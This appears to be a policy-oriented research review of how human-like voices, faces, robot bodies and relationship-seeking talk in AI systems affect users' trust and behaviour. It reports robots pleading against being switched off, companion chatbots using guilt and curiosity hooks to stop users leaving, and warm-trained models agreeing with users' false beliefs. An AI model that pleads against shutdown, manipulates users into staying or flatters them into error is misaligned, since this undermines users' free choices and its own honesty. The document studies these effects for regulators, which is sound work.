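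Human-like interjections and fillers still raised responses by about 13 points and interest by about 14 among drivers who heard the disclosure. But those drivers may not have fully understood that they were talking to a machine. In the sample calls that Xu and colleagues published, the bot introduces itself as an "AI customer service" and then, in its next turn, as "the dispatcher". A driver could easily have believed the second description, or assumed that a person had come on the line. A single spoken disclosure at the start of a call is weak if the rest of the script contradicts it.

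Adding more human-like cues did not always increase the effect. Interest was 6.4 points higher with fillers alone than with fillers and interjections combined. Xu and colleagues think that human-like speech works by raising trust, and report that drivers told the more human-like bot more about themselves. The pauses may also have given people who had just picked up the phone more time to take in the offer.

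The company adopted the human-like features after the experiment. Among 572 drivers whom the bot called both before and after the change, responses rose by about 7 points and interest by 12. Other things may also have changed, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. The adoption does show that a company will keep a cue that works. None of this establishes that the features harmed the drivers. They heard about paid work, and showing interest did not commit them to a price.

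A voice's tone can matter as well, but no voice seems to work best everywhere. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls. Gentle and stern tones were more persuasive than a coquettish one, and statements worked better than questions. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its apparent sex mattered only in combination with tone. The effects also varied with the customer's sex, the price of the product, the type of city and the day of the week. These results don't support a rule against young-sounding or female-sounding sales voices, although a regulator might still object to such voices because they can reinforce stereotypes.

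*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects. The researchers tested female Mandarin voices that sounded authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant. In a question-answering task, the authoritative voice raised the share of participants who chose a promoted false answer from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, it raised the share who chose the promoted option from 2.9% to 61.7%. Participants often did not notice the manipulation. The main experiment had only 36 participants, so the true effects are probably much smaller. These figures should not guide a rule until someone repeats the experiment with far more people, preferably in a real shop. Even so, the result gives regulators a reason to examine authoritative and urgent voices, which they may overlook if they worry only about warmth.

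### Persuasion in conversation and familiar voices

Language models can change people's minds through text alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that a leading model was more persuasive than expert humans in typed conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. It also cites recent studies in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same kind of message in text. Direct comparisons between speaking and typing chatbots are scarce. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a language model changed opinions both in text and aloud, but only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they could also read a transcript. Comparing them with the 32 people in the closest text group could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.75 or more. A regulator concerned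 about political persuasion would gain little by restricting voice but not text.

Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so a product could speak like its user or like someone the user knows. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Scott Schanke, Gordon Burtch and Gautam Ray had people play an investment game with a talking bot, similar to the trust game in the ten-country project. People trusted the bot significantly more when it spoke in a copy of their own voice. Unlike small talk in text, this single cue changed how people behaved with money. Telling them that their partner was a bot did not alter the effect, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell.

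A familiar person's voice seems to have less influence. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character a copy of a real person's voice and tested whether participants' ratings of the character moved closer to their ratings of that person. In the first study, 17 students heard their lecturer's copied voice, and the ratings moved closer for likeability and agreeableness. In the second, 65 followers of an online content creator heard the creator's copied voice, and the ratings moved closer only for extraversion, one of eight outcomes. If the voice had no effect, at least one of eight independent tests would come out significant about a third of the time.

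This is only partly reassuring. The clips lasted 14 and 43 seconds, and many participants commented on the character's stiff face. The trust measure recorded how closely trust in the character matched trust in the creator, so it could not show directly whether the familiar voice made people trust the character more. The researchers also did not test the voice of a parent or partner. Kuch and colleagues cite work on telephone scams in which copied familiar voices remained persuasive in emotional situations despite technical flaws. They advise against using familiar voices by default and against using anyone's voice without explicit consent.

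### What a rule on voice could restrict

The evidence does not support a ban on synthetic voices or on the word "I". Adding a voice to text made people judge the answers only slightly more accurate. In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an authoritative voice led people to accept false answers, but the experiment varied the style of the voice, not whether there was one. That result is a reason to examine how a product sounds, but not to ban its voice. A ban on voices would also take spoken answers away from people who cannot easily read a screen.

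Copies of the user's own voice are the strongest candidate for restriction, at least in products that sell something or give financial advice. Using such a copy changed behaviour in a controlled experiment, disclosure did not weaken the effect, and most products can work without it. If the feature had to be off by default, people who have lost their speech could still turn it on. Copying another person's voice should require that person's consent, because people have a right to control their own voice and copies can be used to impersonate them. These reasons don't depend on proof that personality carries over.

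Scripted hesitations are a harder case because they had a large effect on drivers, and the disclosure in that experiment did not remove it. A bot reading a prepared script doesn't need to search for words, so its "uh" gives the false impression that someone is thinking. That is a good argument for restricting fillers in unsolicited calls that ask for money or a commitment. The argument is much weaker for a voice assistant that someone has chosen to talk to, where pauses may simply make speech easier to follow. Regulators should also want the experiment repeated with a disclosure that the script doesn't contradict, because a clear one might be enough to remove the effect.

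The 28-day trial justifies demanding better data on engaging voices before any restriction. A developer that claims its voice mode reduces dependence should publish the difference between the randomly assigned groups, without adjusting for minutes of use, and include a group that does not use the chatbot.

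## Faces, names and robot bodies

A designer can give a chatbot a name and a picture in minutes. A robot also has a body that moves, looks at people and takes up space in the room. Psychologists have tested faces and bodies on robots for much longer than on chatbots, so the evidence available to regulators on how faces affect people comes mostly from experiments with robots. In some of the best known, a robot begged people not to switch it off or led them away from the exit during a fire alarm. Few of these experiments compared a more human-like robot with a less human-like one, and regulators need that comparison to write a rule on human-like design.

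### Pooled results from robot experiments

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that human-like design has some positive effects. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but it did not make robots seem safer, increase empathy with them or improve people's performance on shared tasks. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, so the overall figure reflects impressions more than behaviour. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covered chatbots as well as robots and found a positive effect on trust across about 11,000 people.

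These averages mix very different cues, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) separates. It pools 44 results on trust, from 4,147 people, and 25 on social presence (the sense of dealing with a social being), from 2,498. Where a study had several versions of a robot, it compares the most human-like with the most machine-like. The table converts the paper's correlations into Cohen's d. In each range, the lower figure counts a result as zero if the study reported only that it was "not significant", and the higher figure leaves those results out.

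| Human-like cue | Effect on trust (d) | Effect on social presence (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.21–0.24 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Voice | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Language | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Movement | 0.41–0.65 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Face (expression and gaze) | 0.35–0.58 | 1.92 (one study of 24 people) |

Appearance had the smallest effect on both outcomes. The confidence interval for its effect on trust includes zero, so these experiments don't clearly show that a human-like shape makes people trust a robot more. What a robot says and how it moves seem to matter more, although the higher figure for movement is probably too high because it leaves out four of the eight studies.

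Xu, Chen and You suggest several reasons why appearance had so little effect. Some robots may have looked human enough to be unsettling, people may have grown used to human-like machines, and some people may trust a machine more when it looks like a machine. They also found that cues had weaker effects on trust when the participants were university students. Much of this research relies on students, so the averages may understate how strongly the wider public reacts.

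### Switching off a robot that objects

In the 2007 study *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues asked people to play the code-breaking game Mastermind with the iCat, a cat-like desktop robot made by Philips. According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers varied how intelligent and how agreeable the robot was. After the game, participants had to switch it off while it pleaded with them. They hesitated for an average of 34.5 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither.

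The robot's intelligence had the strongest influence on the delay, particularly when the robot was also agreeable. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a rule on human-like appearance, since the iCat looked like a cat in every version. Every participant eventually switched the robot off, with an experimenter watching, according to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*. Bartneck told the magazine that people hesitate especially when the robot would lose its memory or personality.

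Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, let 85 participants choose whether to switch off Nao, a small humanoid robot. Participants first worked with Nao on tasks that supposedly served to improve its learning algorithms. The robot chatted like a person with some participants and was businesslike with others. When the time came to switch it off, it stayed silent with half of the participants. It said to the other half, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and told them it was afraid of the dark.

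Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot* reports that 13 of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. With so few participants, the true share of refusals could plausibly be from 19% to 45%. The researchers chose at random who heard the plea, so they can attribute the refusals to it, but they can't tell whether the stated fear or the direct request had more effect.

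The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that, in a questionnaire, the most common reason people gave for leaving the robot on was feeling sorry for it, followed by not wanting to act against its will. A couple of people were worried about spoiling the experiment. People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot objected, rather than a friendly one, and Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. Only about 21 people saw each combination, so this surprising result needs a larger test. If it holds, a rule that targeted friendly conversation would miss the design that delayed people most.

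*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covered 162 studies in which people interacted with either a machine or a human that behaved in the same way. People trusted the two about equally and performed about as well with either, but they were less generous and less morally engaged towards the machines. People do feel pity for a pleading robot, but it is weaker than their concern for a person. The review's literature search dates from February 2024, so it includes little about reactions to the latest language models.

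### Following a robot's instructions

People can also be influenced by a robot's instructions, even when they have good reason to doubt it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, a robot guided people to a meeting room, and Robinette and colleagues (2016) then set off a smoke machine and a fire alarm. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, though it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

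This result is among the most dramatic in the field, but it provides almost no evidence about human-likeness. The robot was a wheeled machine with illuminated pointers for arms, and no version looked more or less human. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. The more useful lesson for a regulator is that people can rely too much on a machine that barely resembles a person, a problem that a rule on faces and names would not address.

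*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem et al., 2015) tested obedience in a calmer setting. Forty people visited a house where a domestic robot either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then made odd requests, such as asking them to throw away someone else's post or pour orange juice on a plant. People who had seen the mistakes rated the robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did what it asked. Whether the action could be undone mattered more. The result is a reason for caution about using trust questionnaires to predict behaviour.

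Again, the researchers varied the robot's performance and kept its looks the same. According to Xu, Chen and You, Hoffman and colleagues later had the humanoid robot Pepper speak either warmly or coldly, and found that warmth, a human-like cue, offset the bad impression left by its mistakes. This is more worrying than a general rise in trust, because the people affected had just seen a reason to be careful. The effect comes from wording, so a chatbot could produce it too.

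Gaze is one of the few bodily cues that researchers have linked to what people do with money. Xu, Chen and You describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues based on the idea that people behave better when they are being watched. A robot with eye gaze made people feel more moral pressure and was better at prompting voluntary donations than one without it. A charity might welcome this, but a shop could use the same cue to sell extended warranties. The experiment isolates gaze better than the evacuation and household studies isolate any human-like feature. It gives regulators a reason to examine robots that ask for money face to face.

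A human-like partner may also change whom people blame. In a study by Hinds and colleagues, which Xu, Chen and You summarise, people who worked with a human-like robot felt less responsible for the task than those who worked with a machine-like one. If the same happens in hospitals or banks, staff may check the robot's work less carefully, whether or not they say they trust it.

### Children and robot peer pressure

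*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people go along with robots that agree on a wrong answer. It used the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which people say which of several lines matches another in length. The right answer is obvious, but the others in the group sometimes all give the same wrong one. Adults gave in to a group of humans but not to three Nao robots. Children aged seven to nine did give in to the robots. Their accuracy fell from 87% alone to 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers.

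Only 43 children took part, and the researchers compared having a group of robots present with having no group, so they can't tell whether the robots' faces and bodies mattered or whether three voices from a loudspeaker would have had the same effect. Some children may have thought the robots were cleverer than they were, while others may not have wanted to disagree. Even so, a regulator should not assume that evidence from adults holds for children. The adults in this experiment resisted the robots, so a study of adults alone would have suggested that robot peer pressure was harmless.

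### Body against voice

In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) varied an assistant's body and voice separately to test whether a body adds anything to a voice. Almost 800 people each watched one three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto planning a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker with pulsing lights or a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. The researchers paired each version with four voices: a basic computer voice, a more advanced AI-generated voice, a recorded human voice, and the same human voice edited to sound robotic.

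Participants complained that the edited voice was weird, unclear or unpleasant, so the researchers based their main conclusions on the other three. Among those, neither the body nor the voice had a significant effect on trust, whether participants rated Otto as a person (on its benevolence and integrity, for example) or as a tool (on its reliability and helpfulness). The voice's effect on trust in Otto as a tool narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so the results don't show that voice made no difference.

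Both cues affected how human-like Otto seemed. The gap in ratings between the basic computer voice and the human voice was about four times as large as the gap between the two bodies. Unexpectedly, people rated the speaker as slightly more human-like than the robot. Perhaps the speaker left them free to imagine a person, while the robot showed them a machine with glowing eyes. The result conflicts with a 2023 experiment by Luo and colleagues, cited by Haresamudram and colleagues, in which robots with a voice seemed more human-like than voice-only assistants. A particular robot's design may matter more than whether the product has a body.

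The null result on trust is less informative than the sample size suggests. Otto completed every task, and typical trust ratings were already 5 or 6 out of 7, which left little room for a more human voice to raise them. Participants also only watched someone else use the assistant, so the study could not test whether they would hand over their own card details or accept a bad hotel, which is the kind of trust that matters most here.

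### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but only up to a point. He suggested that when a robot looks almost human, small flaws make it eerie and people like it much less, but that they like it more again if it looks completely human. He called this drop the uncanny valley. If he was right, there is a natural limit to how human-like a company can make its robots before it puts off its own customers.

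The first part of the curve has good support. *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs) pooled 131 ratings of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants, and found that people liked robots more as human-likeness rose from low to medium. But the studies included too few highly human-like robots to test whether liking then falls. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) lists measures that range from ratings of eeriness to how long people look at something and whether they avoid it. Measurement is difficult because these could disagree, since a person might call a robot eerie and still look at it for a long time.

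Mismatched cues may explain some of the discomfort. Xu, Chen and You describe a study in which people were less willing to disclose private information to an on-screen agent when it had a human-like face and a machine voice, or the reverse. They were more willing when both the face and the voice were machine-like. This fits the suggestion in the previous sections that a human-like surface can backfire when the rest of the product doesn't match it. It also means that removing a cue could increase trust in a product if that cue didn't fit the others.

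Reani and colleagues cite some evidence of a similar curve in finance. In work by Aubel and colleagues, the appearance of a banking agent ranged from machine-like to human-like, and perceived risk changed direction along that range in a pattern that resembled the uncanny valley.

Regulators should not rely on the uncanny valley to protect people. A company whose avatar unsettles customers has a strong incentive to fix the flaws, and fixing them removes the discomfort but not any influence on the user. Mori's idea is also mainly about appearance and movement, so the effect offers little protection against a text-only companion chatbot. People may also trust a machine that looks odd. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of the valley's effect on trust, includes an experiment at a university in Seoul with a small, mechanical-looking robot. People who held its hand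 when it was heated to 40°C reported more friendship and trust than people who held a cold hand or none. The experiment used only one robot and a narrow group of participants, but it shows how a single pleasant cue might compensate for an awkward body.

### Photos, names and avatars on screens

Most chatbots have no more than a small picture and a name, which are weaker cues than a body. In the investment experiment by Reani and colleagues, the name had no effect of its own on how human-like the chatbot seemed, and the photo's effect was borderline (p = 0.050 after correction for multiple tests).

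Comparing individual versions of the chatbot reveals more than averaging over all eight. The version with a photo, a name and friendly writing scored 0.57 points higher for human-likeness on the seven-point scale than the fully machine-like version (d = 0.35), and 0.65 points higher than the version with the photo, the name and machine-like writing. So giving the machine-like chatbot a human face and name did not make it seem more human. Its average was 0.08 points lower, though a difference that small could easily be chance. Changing the way this chatbot writes is therefore the better first step toward making it less human-like.

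Reani and colleagues also conclude that human-likeness lowers the perceived risk of following the chatbot's investment advice because it raises trust, especially among people who know little about finance. If this effect were causal, it would be a good argument for restricting AI financial advisers, but the study's figures are too weak for a financial regulator to justify a ban on photos. The conclusion rests on the same correlations between impressions that the randomised comparison failed to support. In the raw data, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like considered its advice slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.10). The researchers attribute a reduction in perceived risk to trust in the chatbot's competence, but even for people with little financial knowledge, this reduction is only about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of human-likeness.

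Pictures can make a product seem less human or less present. In one study that Xu, Chen and You discuss, a plain text box gave people a much stronger sense of social presence than an agent drawn as a stick figure. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a similar finding from banking, where people saw a highly intelligent chatbot with no visible form as more human-like than an equally intelligent one with a poorly designed appearance. The effect of small visual cues also depends on the chatbot's task. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* found that perceived human-likeness varied greatly with whether the task was computer-like or human-like, and with the user's tendency to see human qualities in things.

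Medical chatbots may be an exception. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (2026) cites research in which human-like features in a symptom-assessment chatbot increased social presence, trust and people's willingness to keep using it. It also cites an experiment in which users reported more trust and satisfaction when a human-like appearance came with empathic replies. People worried about their health may be more receptive to a doctor's face than people comparing investment funds. But a regulator would need a trial that varied the face and the replies separately before restricting doctor-like pictures.

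Other risks don't depend on trust scores. A realistic photo of a doctor or a name such as "Jamie" can lead customers to think they are dealing with a staff member. Everyone in the investment experiment knew they were using an AI system, so the name's weak effect there isn't evidence that names are harmless when people don't know they're using one.

The experiments with photos also provide little evidence about realistic video avatars, which can look at the user, smile and nod while they talk. A still photo has none of the expression, gaze and movement that had some of the largest effects in robots. A developer therefore can't defend a talking face by citing the weak effect of a profile picture. A more relevant experiment would compare the same model, voice and wording with and without the moving face, and measure what people buy, disclose or agree to.

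### From a robot in the room to a chatbot on a phone

Whether robot findings apply to a phone depends partly on how much the robot's physical presence matters. The evidence conflicts. Xu, Chen and You found that human-like cues had a stronger effect on trust when the robot was in the room. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that human-like appearance, movement and voice had stronger effects on trust in remote studies than in face-to-face ones. Both findings come from comparing separate experiments that also differed in their robots, tasks and participants, so either pattern could have little to do with physical presence.

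A better method is to compare the same robot in the room and on a screen. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (2025), Esterwood, Guan and colleagues pooled 34 sets of results from such comparisons. They found no significant difference in how human-like the robot seemed, in social presence or in how engaged people were, and concluded that screens are a viable substitute for physical robots in research.

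That conclusion is too strong, because each outcome rested on only 10 to 12 studies, most of them small, and the results varied a good deal between studies. Nearly all of the measures were self-reports, and Esterwood and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis in which a physical body affected objective measures but not subjective ones. People may describe a robot the same way whether or not it is in the room, but still be more willing to obey it when it is present.

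A regulator can handle this uncertainty by asking which cue produced the result. Pleas and warm apologies are verbal cues that a chatbot can also use, so the robot experiments are a good reason to test them in a chat window. The effect there could be smaller or larger than the 13 refusals out of 43. It could be smaller because closing an app, which the user can reopen a minute later, does not feel much like switching off a small humanoid that has just said it is afraid of the dark. It could be larger because the robots followed a short script with strangers, while a chatbot can adapt its plea to someone it has talked to every day for months.

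A machine needs a body to touch people, stand close to them, or pressure a customer by blocking the door. Findings about these cues should inform rules for robots in shops, care homes and schools, but they have little relevance to rules for text chatbots. An avatar can imitate gaze and facial expression on a screen, so findings about those cues can apply to avatars as well as robots.

The experiment on children is the hardest to classify, because its design does not show that the children needed to see bodies to give in. Several chatbot characters in a group chat could agree with one another just as the three robots did. Repeating the experiment with characters on a tablet would be cheap. Until someone does, a regulator writing rules for children's products has better grounds for restricting groups of characters that press a child to agree than for restricting a single character's name or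 face.

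## Expressed emotion and talk of friendship

A chatbot can claim in text alone to be afraid of the dark, as the robot Nao did. Chatbots also write that they missed the user, that they care, or that they will always be there. The most informative test of such talk is a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. The trial used five levels of friendliness, while most experiments compare one friendly chatbot with one unfriendly one.

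### A dial for friendliness

The researchers controlled the dose with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model is running. If h is the original list and v is the steering vector, the next layer receives

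h + λv

where λ (lambda) is a number that the researchers choose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. In this trial, positive values made it seek a relationship with the user, and negative values made it avoid one.

Kirk and colleagues found v by first having language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They then adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They used v to steer Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

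Instructing a model to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but users can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

A check with 297 people confirmed that raising λ made the model seem more relationship-seeking and hardly affected its coherence. In automated tests, the model's score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Some of the trial's effects may therefore come from flattery rather than from jokes or claims of feeling.

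### Effects after four weeks

The main comparison sets the two relationship-seeking settings against the two relationship-avoiding ones. All differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI assistants are conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
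| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

These are differences from a deliberately cold model. A regulator is more likely to require a neutral manner, and moving from friendly to neutral presumably has a smaller effect.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about personal matters, such as health or relationships, and half to debate British policy. Personal topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as the relationship-seeking manner did. A rule that covered only manner would therefore leave much of the reliance in place.

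Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on well-being over the month. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into two scores. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small benefits or harms for the average adult. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month.

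In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions a month later. One session with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious, so a short test could miss these effects too.

Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. On the last day of the four-week trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye for no extra pay. The 44% who said goodbye reported far more separation distress than those who did not (65.6 against 35.9). However, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. The behavioural test therefore only partly supports the questionnaire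 results.

### Why the middle dose had the strongest effect

Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the friendlier setting of λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the uncanny valley. A chatbot that gushes, or claims to have had personal experiences, may put people off because they don't expect this from a machine.

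The uncanny valley may explain the drop, but people may instead have found constant enthusiasm tiring or disliked the heavier flattery. Incoherent replies don't seem to be the cause, since the model remained coherent at the highest setting. Belief that AI is really conscious, however, kept rising with the dose.

Whatever the explanation, a rule that banned only extravagant displays of feeling would leave the most effective setting legal. Companies have good reason to choose that setting because users also like it best. Recent models already come close to it.

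Letting users choose a chatbot's personality may not protect them. In an exploratory study, *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders. They valued the control, but they also reported greater trust and saw the chatbot as more human-like.

### Why liking fell while attachment grew

With each session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 0.17 points less engaging and the relationship-avoiding models 0.19 points more engaging. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. To explain this, Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between "liking" (the pleasure something gives) and "wanting" (the drive to have it again). People enjoy a joke or a confession less with repetition, but they may still want the company they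 have come to expect.

In many happy marriages, too, excitement fades and attachment deepens. The researchers reply that a healthy relationship brings lasting benefits as it matures. In their trial, the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with relationship-seeking models.

Separation distress rose mostly in the final week, so a simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that people are often sad when something ends. The researchers fixed the number of sessions, so they couldn't observe whether anyone would have used a friendly model more than intended. They measured "wanting" by reported sadness and did not measure cravings or excessive use.

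### The number needed to harm

To find out how many people showed this pattern, the researchers estimated two trends for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress. In 23% of participants, liking fell while distress rose. This was more common with relationship-seeking models, and Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to show the outcome:

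number needed to harm = 1 / (share of exposed people with the outcome − share of unexposed people with it)

They report a number needed to harm of 23, which means the share of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less was about 4.3 percentage points (1/23) higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. That is equivalent to about 43,000 more people per million. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that roughly 21% of people showed this pattern with an avoiding model and 25% with a seeking one. When the researchers compared a relationship-seeking model that discussed personal matters with a relationship-avoiding model that discussed politics, the number needed to harm was 11, or about 91,000 more people per million.

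The figure of 43,000 is very uncertain. It comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, so a two-sided 95% interval would run from about zero to about 87,000.

The number also isn't a count of people with a clinical dependence. The researchers classified participants only by whether each trend went up or down, whereas a clinician would look for lost control and for damage to health, work or relationships. Someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their enthusiasm fell by a point would count, as did about a fifth of the people who talked to a cold model. A regulator can use the number to compare two designs, but not to estimate how many people will need treatment.

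### Chatbots that answer a goodbye with guilt

Kirk's models had no instruction to keep users talking, but some companion apps try to keep a user who says goodbye from leaving. In the audit of 1,200 farewells mentioned earlier, from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), GPT-4o played the user on six apps. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app.

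In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 374 of the 1,000 replies from five commercial apps (37%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 37% as the share of all 1,200 replies; the correct figure is 31%. Its discussion puts the share at "nearly half", which is also too high. De Freitas's 2026 summary of the paper gives the more accurate "over one-third".

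That figure covers very different messages. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", but a message in which the character grabs the user's arm is much harder to excuse. Farewells are also uncommon, appearing in 12% to 23% of the conversations in each of three chatbot datasets. If these rates held for the commercial apps, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations would end with one of these tactics.

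To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five tactics. A button for ending the conversation was clearly visible. In a separate experiment on backlash, 1,137 people read a short exchange of this kind and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

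| Reply to the goodbye | Frequency in the audit (per 1,000 replies) | Average seconds spent after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 46 |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 128 | 43 | 48 |
| Guilt or pleading | 79 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | 74 | 55 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 58 | 98 | 43 |
| Describing physical restraint | 50 | 63 | 74 |
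| Ignoring the goodbye | 12 | not tested | not tested |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer, but even the most effective one added less than a minute and a half on average. The paper's headline figure of "14×" refers to a rise from 0.23 messages to 3.6. People often sent these extra messages without wanting to continue. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In about three-quarters, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, as they might with a person. The tactics did not make the chat more enjoyable.

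Pleading kept people for the shortest time. The most effective message was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which works by making people curious and contains no emotional claim. Laws against emotional claims, such as New York's, therefore need a separate provision for exit tactics if their purpose is to let people leave freely.

Customers are unlikely to solve this problem for regulators. Guilt and physical restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit the app, but the curiosity hook did not. A company that responded to this backlash would drop guilt and restraint and keep the curiosity hook, which works best. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. When asked directly in the experiment, though, people rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral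 farewell, but they didn't hold it against the company. In his 2026 summary, he adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay because they are curious, so teaching users to recognise the hook might help.

These experiments may understate the power of pleading, because participants had only just met Jessie. Guilt did not explain why they stayed. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that an attached user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a companion that seems to need care. He predicts that pleading will work better on more attached users. This is plausible, given that some people left Nao switched on because they felt sorry for it, but it is still only a prediction. The researchers compared 5 and 15 minutes of earlier conversation and found no difference, but they tested only the curiosity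 hook, and neither period is long enough to form a bond.

### Warmth, errors and flattery

Friendly talk can also make a chatbot's answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

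The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on medical questions. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' example, a sad user says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

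Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate, which suggests that the warm style itself caused the errors. One possible reason is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and models learn this habit from human writing. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

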